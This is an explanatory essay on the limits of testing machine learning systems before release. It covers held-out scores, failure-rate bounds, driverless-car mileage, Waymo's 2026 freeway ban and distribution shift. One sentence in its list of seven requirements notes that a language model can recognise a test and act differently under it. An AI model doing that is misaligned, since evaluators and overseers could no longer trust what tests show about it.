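# Can a machine learning system be fully tested before it is deployed?

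## What it would mean to test a learning system fully

A machine learning system is software that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote out. To build one that spots tumours or scores loan applications, developers collect past cases with known answers, and an automatic procedure called training fits a mathematical function, the model, to those cases. Hospitals, banks and car companies then run the model on new cases whose answers nobody knows yet.

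Before release, developers test the model, usually on past cases that they kept out of training. They use the data they could get, which comes from one place and time, while people use the system elsewhere and later. Whether such a test can ever be complete, so that someone who has seen the results knows how the system will behave in use, depends a good deal on what "complete" means.

### How developers build and score a model

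*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) uses the example of a program that takes a radiology image and a few facts about the patient, such as age and medical history, and returns yes or no for cancer. To build it, a developer needs a training set of old images, each labeled with whether the patient had cancer. The model is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Image models commonly have millions of them. Training runs the images through the formula, measures how far the answers are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats.

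Before training, the developer decides how large the formula should be, how much it can change at each step (the learning rate) and how long to train it. These settings are called hyperparameters. They matter because a model with too much freedom, or too much training, can memorize its training images. It then gives perfect answers for the patients in the training data but useless ones for new patients, a fault known as overfitting.

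The standard defence is to hold back some of the data. Developers split their cases into a training set, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set that they leave alone until the end. Scoring the model on the test set is called the held-out test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A benchmark is a held-out test that many groups share, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how a new method now earns acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score on one. Scores on some benchmarks can barely improve any further. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, current methods get about 99.87 percent right.

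To write down what the score estimates, let x stand for an input (the scan), y for the correct answer and f for the model, so that f(x) is the model's answer. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each answer. For a yes-or-no question the usual price is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a predicted number it may be the square of the difference. Let P be the distribution, meaning how often each kind of case turns up in a given place and period: how many patients are over seventy, how many have cancer, which make of scanner took the picture. The risk of the model is its average loss over that distribution:

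R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], where (X, Y) is a random case from P

E stands for the expected value, the average over a very long run of cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) and *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) both build on this formula. With a 0-or-1 loss, risk is the share of cases the model gets wrong. Developers can't calculate the risk because they don't have the whole of P, so they estimate it by averaging the loss over n test cases.

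### What a good held-out score guarantees

The estimate is a good one, provided that the test cases are independent random draws from P and that the developer settled on the model without looking at them. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), it has no bias in either direction, and the gap between estimate and truth shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so that four times as many cases roughly halve it. The underlying result is Hoeffding's inequality, from which *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives a bound for any classifier fixed in advance. In its one-sided form, with probability at least 1 − δ:

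true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 test scans and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. If a model got 2 percent of those scans wrong, its developer could conclude, at that confidence level, that its true error rate is no more than about 3.2 percent. The bound does not depend on how the model works, so it holds for a three-line rule and for a network with a billion parameters, even if nobody understands either one.

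It is also a narrow guarantee. D'Amour and colleagues describe the held-out test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. "Aggregate" means that every case counts equally. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that an ordinary test of a stop-sign detector ignores whether the picture includes pedestrians or cyclists, and that a system with 99 percent accuracy can have severe faults within the remaining 1 percent. In Kästner's more extreme example, one person in 2,000 at a screening clinic has cancer, so a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9 percent of the time but misses everyone who has it.

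Developers can respond by reporting recall (the share of actual cancers that the model found) separately, or by breaking the score down by age group or scanner. They can also choose a loss function that penalizes a missed cancer a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm. These measures help, but someone has to know in advance which groups and which errors matter, and each group needs enough test cases of its own.

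The requirement that cases come from the same distribution is the bigger restriction. If the hospital buys a new scanner, or the developer sells the software to a clinic in another country, P changes (this is called distribution shift) and the bound no longer applies.

A test result also applies only to the model that was tested. Luo and Barber separate two questions that researchers often confuse: how well a particular fitted model performs, and how well the training procedure performs on average across fresh training sets of the same size. A held-out set of reasonable size is enough to judge the fitted model. They prove that a developer who can only run the procedure and look at the results needs many times more data to judge it than a single training run uses. A company that retrains its model every month therefore has a new model to test every month, whatever last month's score was.

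The guarantee also lapses if developers keep reusing the same test set. Someone who tries fifty models on it and keeps the best will get a score that is too high, because part of that model's lead is luck with those particular cases. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

### Three meanings of "fully tested"

In a full test, taken literally, the tester tries every possible input. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long this would take for a very simple device, a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample of the inputs, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded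 that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". This is slightly overstated. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that some functions have a small, finite set of inputs, and a tester who tries them all has proved the function correct.

An image model has far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. That makes 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power 150,528 possible inputs. This number has 362,508 digits, whereas Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴ has 17. Nearly all of these images are coloured static that no scanner will ever produce, but testing all the realistic ones is also infeasible, because nobody has a list of them and there are still far too many.

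Dijkstra's solution was to structure a program so that a programmer can demonstrate that it is correct, instead of treating it as a black box. This requires a specification, a written statement of what the program should do. Kästner gives the example of a function that returns the day after a given date. The Gregorian calendar determines the right output for every input, so one wrong date is a bug. No comparable specification exists for deciding whether a scan shows cancer. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write the rule down, and they accept from the start that the model will get some scans wrong. Kästner therefore advises against calling a model correct or buggy and, following the statistician George Box, asks instead whether it is good enough for a particular application.

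Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the lack of one for learning systems to their randomness and to the way they can keep changing as they learn. Kästner instead attributes it to the lack of a specification, and seems to be right for most predictive models. Once training ends, such a model gives the same answer for the same scan every time, but running it again doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

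Testers have partial substitutes for a complete specification. They can run several systems built for the same task and look at the cases where they disagree, though the systems may all share a mistake. They can also check, without labels, relations that ought to hold whatever the right answer is. For example, cropping the edge of a scan slightly should not change the diagnosis, and raising an applicant's income should not lower the suggested credit limit. Each of these relations specifies only part of the correct behavior, and nobody knows how to collect enough of them to define cancer.

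A more modest meaning of "fully tested" is that the developers can state a ceiling on the failure rate (per case, per mile or per conversation) and their confidence in it, without making a claim about each individual input. Luo and Barber set out the statistics for training procedures, and the same form works for a single model. The developers choose a threshold τ for the risk and a tolerated chance of error α, say 5 percent. They then set a pass mark that a model with a risk of τ or higher would reach at most 5 percent of the time. One way to do this is to compute a confidence interval for the risk and pass the model only if the whole interval lies below τ. Such a test is possible in principle, but the number of trials it takes depends on how rare the failures have to be, and the ceiling holds only for the distribution from which the trials were drawn.

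Companies and regulators have to decide whether to release a particular system now. For them, "fully tested" can mean that there is enough evidence to make that decision, and the standard depends on how the system will be used. Kästner observes that 99 percent accuracy may be exceptionally good for cancer prognosis but terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions, while 10 percent may be enough in drug discovery, where users will tolerate many false leads.

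The driverless-taxi company Waymo has published its own version of this standard. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company uses before it approves a release. They include predicted collisions per million miles against a human benchmark, performance in conflicts that other road users start, compliance with traffic rules, and cybersecurity. No single criterion is sufficient, and according to the paper, nobody can yet combine the risks from all sources into one figure. A safety board makes the final decision, partly by judgement. Its approval covers one configuration of hardware and software in specified locations, and the board can limit how many miles the fleet may drive there.

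This is a sensible way to decide, and probably the only workable one for a system that complicated, but it makes "fully" depend on who is judging. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much risk the company accepts. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for release.

### What a full test would require

Ruling out exhaustive testing leaves a bounded failure rate and a well-supported decision to release, and the decision depends heavily on estimates of the failure rate. Both concern the future. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, requires developers to have enough evidence to be confident that a model will meet its safety requirements throughout operation, in every operating scenario they have defined. One difficulty it lists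 is that developers must make, specify and verify assumptions about the environment. Seven things would have to be true for a test before release to support such claims. The following sections examine them in the order given here.

1. There are enough trials. The failures that matter may be rare, and the developers have to run enough cases either to see them or to be entitled to call them rare.
2. The trials come from the place of use, with its people, equipment and conditions. Together these make up the deployment domain.
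3. The test tells apart models that will behave differently. If two models get the same score and then part ways in use, the score was no basis for choosing between them.
4. The developers know the domain well enough to choose training data and settings for it, even when they have few cases from it or none.
5. The world stays the same for as long as people use the system.
6. Using the system does not alter the world. A traffic forecast that sends drivers onto another road has changed the traffic it was forecasting.
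7. The system behaves the same under test as in use. A scan classifier with fixed parameters gives the same scan the same answer in both, but a language model can sometimes recognise a test, and may act differently when it does.

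## How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

Whether a developer can run enough trials depends on how rare the failures have to be, and some claims are easy to test. Suppose a stop-sign detector has to get fewer than 2 in every 1,000 pictures wrong, and its developer has 100,000 labelled pictures that were not used in training. A detector with a true failure rate of 2 in 1,000 would make about 200 mistakes, and chance would rarely move the count by more than 28 either way. The developer can therefore pass a detector if it makes 175 mistakes or fewer. A detector with a true failure rate of 2 in 1,000 or higher would pass less than 5 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 1.5 in 1,000 would pass about 98 percent of the time.

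Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the error ceiling in the previous section, is too loose to show that failures are this rare. With 100,000 cases it adds 0.39 percentage points to the observed error, and the limit here is only 0.2. It is loose because it also has to hold for models that are wrong half the time, whose scores vary a lot by chance. Counts of rare failures vary much less, so a developer can get a tighter ceiling by calculating it directly from the count.

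### The bound from a run without failures

Showing that a system has a low failure rate takes a long run of trials, and the run is shortest when no trial fails. Let p be the failure rate per trial and R = 1 − p the reliability, the chance that a single trial succeeds. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance that all n trials succeed is Rⁿ.

For a detector on the 0.002 limit, R is 0.998. It gets through 100 pictures without a mistake 82 percent of the time, so a clean run of 100 is almost worthless as evidence. It gets through 1,000 about 14 percent of the time and 1,500 just under 5 percent of the time. A developer who has seen 1,500 clean trials can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.002. In general, the confidence that a clean run supports is

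C = 1 − Rⁿ

To find how many trials a chosen confidence takes, rearrange this to Rⁿ = 1 − C and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When p is small, ln(R) is about −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the formula at 95 percent confidence simplifies to n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99 percent confidence and 0.7 for 50 percent. Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. If a chatbot must give its worst replies less than once in ten million conversations, the developer would need about 30 million conversations without such a reply to show this at 95 percent confidence.

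The 95 percent is not the probability that the system is good enough, because that also depends on how plausible it was before the test. A test can allow for failures, but it then needs more trials. A developer who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7/p trials to establish the same ceiling on the failure rate, and one who tolerates two needs about 6.3/p.

The assumptions matter more than the confidence level. If the 100,000 pictures are frames from a few hours of video, hundreds may show the same sign in the same light, so there are far fewer independent trials than pictures. Somebody also has to notice each failure, which is easy when every picture has a label but harder when a car brakes a little late without causing an accident. p applies to only one fitted model, so a developer who repairs the detector after a mistake has to start the count again.

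### How many miles a driverless car needs

For a self-driving car, each mile on the road can count as a trial. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to show that such cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for a clean run, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

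This was the least demanding of the report's three calculations, because it assumes no failures and only sets an upper limit on the rate. To estimate the rate itself, a tester has to observe failures. With x failures, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate, so a margin of 20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before that many people had died, and if the test were run before release, those deaths would occur during testing.

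The last calculation assumes a fleet whose true death rate per mile is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the fleet is better takes about 5 billion miles if the tester accepts an even chance of missing the difference. Raising the chance of detecting it (the power of the study) to 80 percent takes 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock repeated all three calculations for injuries and for crashes, which are about 70 and 170 times as common as deaths.

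| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a clean run, that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a fleet 20 percent better than humans is better, with 80 percent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

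Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, along with pilot schemes and rules that adapt to new evidence. They also considered their figures optimistic. The human death rate is an estimate too, and it changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

The well-known figure of 11 billion miles depends heavily on the 20 percent improvement. Smaller improvements are harder to detect, so a 5 percent improvement requires 215 billion miles, while a large one requires far fewer. Over 580 million miles, human drivers would cause about six deaths on average, and a fleet that kills 80 percent fewer people would cause between one and two. If the test allows at most two deaths, that fleet has about an 87 percent chance of passing, while a fleet no better than human drivers has about a 5 percent chance. A few thousand taxis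 could feasibly drive 580 million miles, but 100 test cars could not.

### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis. Computers that fly aircraft or control reactors have to fail far less often than human drivers do, and a common requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test such a system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy would therefore take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Such systems are expensive, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

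Another method, known as reliability growth modelling, is to fix bugs as testers find them and extrapolate the trend in the failure rate. In one experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98 percent to less than a tenth of a percent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before. Finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years of running time, so nobody could check whether the trend had continued.

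Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is tiny. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can measure independence at such low failure rates, and experiments with multiple versions had not supported the assumption of independence.

Software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayes' rule to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then watches the system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50 percent chance of completing another 1,000. Being 99 percent sure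 of a ten-hour flight takes 990 hours without failure, which is manageable, but reducing the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion takes about 10 billion hours. In an earlier paper that Butler and Finelli quote, Littlewood wrote that even if a system had reached such a standard, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time".

Airliners may well have met the standard, but test hours alone could not have shown it. The argument is weaker for most learning systems because they are held to lower standards. Butler and Finelli reserved "ultrareliable" for systems that fail less than once in 10 million hours. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human drivers in RAND's calculation is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, which is slightly too high for that class and about 2,700 times the rate the aircraft standard allows. The reliability expected of cars is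 therefore near the limit of what counting failures can establish, while an acceptable error rate of a few percent for a cancer classifier is well within it.

### Getting by with fewer trials

The rule of three uses only the trial results. Developers usually also have evidence from design reviews, tests on closed tracks and the record of earlier versions. Bayesian statistics lets them express this evidence as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trials begin. However, few people can honestly specify the whole prior, and an optimistic prior produces an optimistic answer.

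Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and other reliability researchers developed, is an attempt to fix this. The assessor commits to one or two statements that the evidence supports, and the method then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Suppose the assessor is willing to state, with probability θ, that a car's death rate is no more than some goal ε, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it does not exceed the human rate b. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε. It puts the rest just above b, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without a death, the assessor reaches 95 percent when

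n = ln( 19(1 − θ) / θ ) / (b − ε)

The 19 appears because a probability of 95 percent is the same as odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the goal is a tenth of the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that the car meets it needs about 76 million clean miles, little more than a quarter of RAND's 275 million. Starting at 50 percent, the assessor needs 300 million, so that prior doesn't reduce the miles required below RAND's figure. Starting at 10 percent raises the requirement to about 520 million.

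The saving applies to an assessor who is already 90 percent sure and wants to be 95 percent sure. Justifying that initial 90 percent is the hard part. If it rests on the record of earlier versions, the assessor is assuming that the new version is no worse, and a software update can break things that used to work. The formula also applies only if no fatal crash occurs during testing. If one does, the assessor must also assume a lower limit on the death rate before the method gives a useful answer.

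Simulation removes the limit on miles, since a company with enough computers can simulate billions. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

This is useful evidence about the crashes that people cause, many of which involve speeding, alcohol or distraction. Turning it into a death rate requires assuming that simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones, and that the set of situations is complete. The second assumption is harder to defend here, because a collection of human crashes leaves out situations that people handle without trouble but software does not.

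Testers can also speed up the trials. Butler and Finelli looked at systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly on a test bench. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its trials can't be sped up this way. If a system received one input a day and needed a tenth of a second to process it, testers could check it against the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months. Many predictive models also receive inputs more slowly than they can process them. A hospital might send a few scans an hour to a classifier that can read thousands in that time. But someone has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the test. With scans it nearly always does, so testers run out of labelled cases before they run out of computer time.

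A different kind of acceleration is to make the dangerous situations more common in testing than they are on the road. It rests on splitting up the failure rate:

failure rate = sum over situations of (how often the situation occurs × how often the system fails in it)

Testers can quickly measure how often a system fails in a rare situation, such as an emergency stop, by staging it a few hundred times instead of waiting years for it to occur that often. They then weight the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs in real use, and add up the results. This can greatly reduce the number of trials, but testers need a source for the real frequencies, and the total leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

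### What driverless miles have shown since

Waymo now has the miles that RAND's hypothetical fleet lacked, reporting that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. By its figures, they were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77 for similar driving in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the human rate.

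Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file. The data are public, and its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The most disputable choice is the correction for the estimated 32 percent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Waymo applies no such correction to crashes in which an airbag inflates, and still finds 82 percent fewer. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. These results are unlikely to be luck. RAND thought this question would take years of test-driving to answer, but it now has an answer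 for injuries on the kinds of street where Waymo has driven most.

Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths in the areas where it operates, so it publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes. Its total is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths, compared with a national rate that includes freeways and country roads. At that rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few to show whether a fleet is somewhat better or somewhat worse than people. The serious-injury figures make a lower death rate likely if deaths fall roughly as much as serious injuries, and Waymo's reconstructions also suggest a lower rate. This evidence is indirect, and a direct count will take longer.

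The cars also drove these miles after release, too late to help anyone decide whether to release them. Paying passengers and other road users were therefore part of the experiment. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds on this point, because nobody drove 271 million test miles before opening the service.

No single system drove all these miles, either. Waymo combines all its software and hardware releases in the headline figures, since dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. Recent releases account for the most miles because the fleet has grown so quickly. In July 2026 Quartz reported a total of over 220 million miles through March, so the cars drove roughly 50 million from January through March. If one release had driven all the miles in that quarter, at Waymo's average rate it would have had about 34 injury crashes, compared with nearly 190 expected under the human benchmark.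 The data would easily show that this release was better than human drivers. But a quarter without any deaths would only show that the release's death rate was at most 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the national human rate. A developer who updates the software every few months will never collect enough miles on one release to lower that limit, unless the fleet becomes many times larger.

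The pooled record supports a claim about how Waymo builds and approves its releases. This is, on a much larger scale, Luo and Barber's distinction between a fitted model and the procedure that produced it. Waymo treats the record in much the same way, as a check on its approval process after release. That seems right. A long series of good releases is a fair reason to expect the next one to be good, though one bad update could prove that inference wrong.

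### The freeway closures

The 82 percent also covers only surface streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) cites a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the company's cars had been on California freeways for years before it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Despite that long period of testing, California later banned Waymo from freeways.

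On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in California. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several had passed ramp closures and entered work sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other cities too.

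On November 20, Waymo announced two more recalls, one involving closed freeway lanes and the other involving traffic directed by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Waymo stated that the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they would add nothing to a count of injury crashes, even one that includes freeways. The fault would appear in that count only after it had hurt someone. The average is still the right figure for a city that wants to know how many people will be injured in total, and Waymo's cars may be safer than human drivers on freeways too. But road workers bear most of the risk from this fault, and their risk could be high even if the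 average across millions of ordinary miles is low.

The closures also break the assumptions behind the clean-run formula. When three cars enter the same closure on the same day, their failures are not independent. The cars run the same software and met the same cones, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the others. A human fleet is less prone to this because its drivers are different people. The repairs after May also changed the system, so new evidence was needed of how it behaved at closures. According to Paoletto, the department noted that the incursions recurred despite corrective measures.

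Driving more miles would be a slow way to get that evidence, as some invented numbers show. If a car meets a closure once in 50,000 freeway miles and wrongly enters one in ten, it makes one incursion every 500,000 miles, which is easy to miss in an average. To show with 95 percent confidence that a repaired car enters fewer than one in 100, Waymo would need about 300 closures without a mistake. Meeting that many on the road would take 15 million freeway miles. A team could stage them on a test track in weeks, though the cones, signs, lighting and lane layouts would have to vary as much as they do on real freeways. California's conditions for lifting the ban are closer to staged tests. Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. In the meantime, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the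 car.

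## Testing in one place and using the system in another

The trial counts in the last section apply only to the conditions in which the trials took place. Waymo could not tell from its record on surface streets how its cars would handle a closed freeway lane. Medical software has the same problem, because developers usually test a model on held-out cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data and then sell it to other hospitals.

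Call the place that supplied the data the source domain, S, and the place of use the target domain, T. Each has its own distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y, which can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Researchers name the kinds of distribution shift after the distribution that changes. P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y) is how often each answer occurs. P(Y | X) is the chance of each answer given the input, and P(X | Y) is the chance of each input given the answer.

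### How two places can differ

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on someone's office mailbox and then used on the same person's home mailbox. The owner's idea of spam hasn't changed, but the filter was trained on few personal messages and may throw many of them out.

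Under label shift, the frequency of each label, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for a given label, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, a disease may look identical in a specialist ward and a screening clinic but be ten times as common in the ward.

Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. In an emergency department, a high white-cell count suggests infection. On a ward where many patients take steroids, which raise the count even without infection, a high count is weaker evidence. Such differences can arise within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services of a single hospital and finds that only blood lactate was consistently associated with sepsis in all of them. In some services, white-cell counts did not separate patients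 with sepsis from the rest. Some of that variation may only reflect how few patients a service had.

Differences in equipment or record-keeping can cause any of these shifts even when the patients are the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the true value of an input from the value that reaches the model. For example, if one hospital's software fills in missing lactate results as zero, a recorded zero no longer means what it meant in the training data, even though the hospital's patients are no different from those elsewhere.

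Label shift is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose two hospitals install an alarm for some condition. The alarm has 80 percent sensitivity (the medical word for recall), meaning that it goes off for 80 percent of patients who have the condition, and 90 percent specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90 percent of patients who don't.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20 percent have the condition | 2 percent have the condition |
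|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67 percent | 14 percent |

The alarm itself has not changed, but six out of seven alerts at the second hospital will be false. As in the cancer-screening example, measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem, because accuracy is slightly higher at the second hospital (89.8 percent) than at the first (88 percent).

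For sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence π (the share of patients who have the condition), the share of correct alerts is

sπ / ( sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π) )

If the hospitals differ only by label shift, the second one needs only its own prevalence to calculate what share of its alerts will be correct. Covariate shift and concept shift can't be corrected for so simply.

### What theory can promise about a new place

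Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known limit on a model's error in a new domain. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it is

error in T ≤ error in S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The held-out test estimates the error in S. The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ with respect to the family of models being considered, such as all models that compare a weighted sum of ten measurements with a cutoff. Any two models in the family disagree with each other at some rate in S and at some rate in T. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of models, is ½ d. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so a developer can estimate d from unlabelled scans. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error in S and T that any single model in the family achieves.

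The proof is short. Let g be that best joint model and f the model the developer wants to use.

1. In T, f can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in T at most ½ d more often than they do in S.
3. In S, they disagree only where one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound assumes a yes-or-no task, independent random samples from both domains and a model family of limited complexity. It does not assume that P(Y | X) is the same in both domains. If the same scan means cancer in one place and not in the other, no single model can do well in both, and λ is large. But calculating λ requires labels from the target domain, which the developer lacks. This problem mostly remains in later work, and most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues list contain a term that cannot be estimated.

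The theory is more useful for identifying what has to be true for test results to carry over than for calculating a number, because even the part that can be estimated is loose. For the models that weigh ten measurements, with 100,000 unlabelled cases from each hospital, the allowance for sampling error alone is about 21 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. For a large neural network, it would exceed 100. By the Hoeffding bound from the first section, a thousand labelled cases from the target hospital would give a ceiling only 3.9 points above the observed error, with no need for d or λ.

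*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a method can succeed with labelled cases from S but only unlabelled cases from T. Researchers had relied on three assumptions: the inputs look similar in both domains, some model in the family does well in both, and P(Y | X) is the same in both. The first two together are enough to guarantee success. If either is missing, adding the third does not restore the guarantee. For every method, however many cases it receives, there is then a target domain that satisfies the remaining assumptions and in which the method has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the cases wrong.

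One of their constructions shows why. The inputs are closely spaced points on a line. Source cases fall only on the odd points, and all have the answer "no". Target cases fall only on the even points. A model that just picks a cutoff along the line can barely separate the two sets. Since no point occurs in both domains, P(Y | X) counts as unchanged whatever the answers on the even points are. The learner gets the same data whether those answers are all "no" or all "yes". For any model it returns, the error rates on the target cases under these two possibilities add up to 100 percent, so at least one is 50 percent or more.

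Unlike the cases in the odd-and-even example, real patients with similar records usually have similar risks, and the same researchers accept that adaptation clearly works in practice. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on these assumptions alone, but they do not imply that a model will fail when it is moved to a new setting. They also apply only when no target cases are labelled. In the odd-and-even example, a single labelled target case would reveal which possibility was true.

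The same researchers tested reweighting, a common remedy. For example, if patients over seventy are twice as common at the new hospital, the developer counts each one in the old data twice. The researchers constructed two tasks in which the learner receives identical data. Reweighting cut the target error from 100 percent to zero in the first task and raised it from zero to 100 percent in the second. In the second task, the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), had changed, which the learner could not detect from unlabelled data.

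### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment is more successful, so hospitals want software that warns doctors. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic had built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

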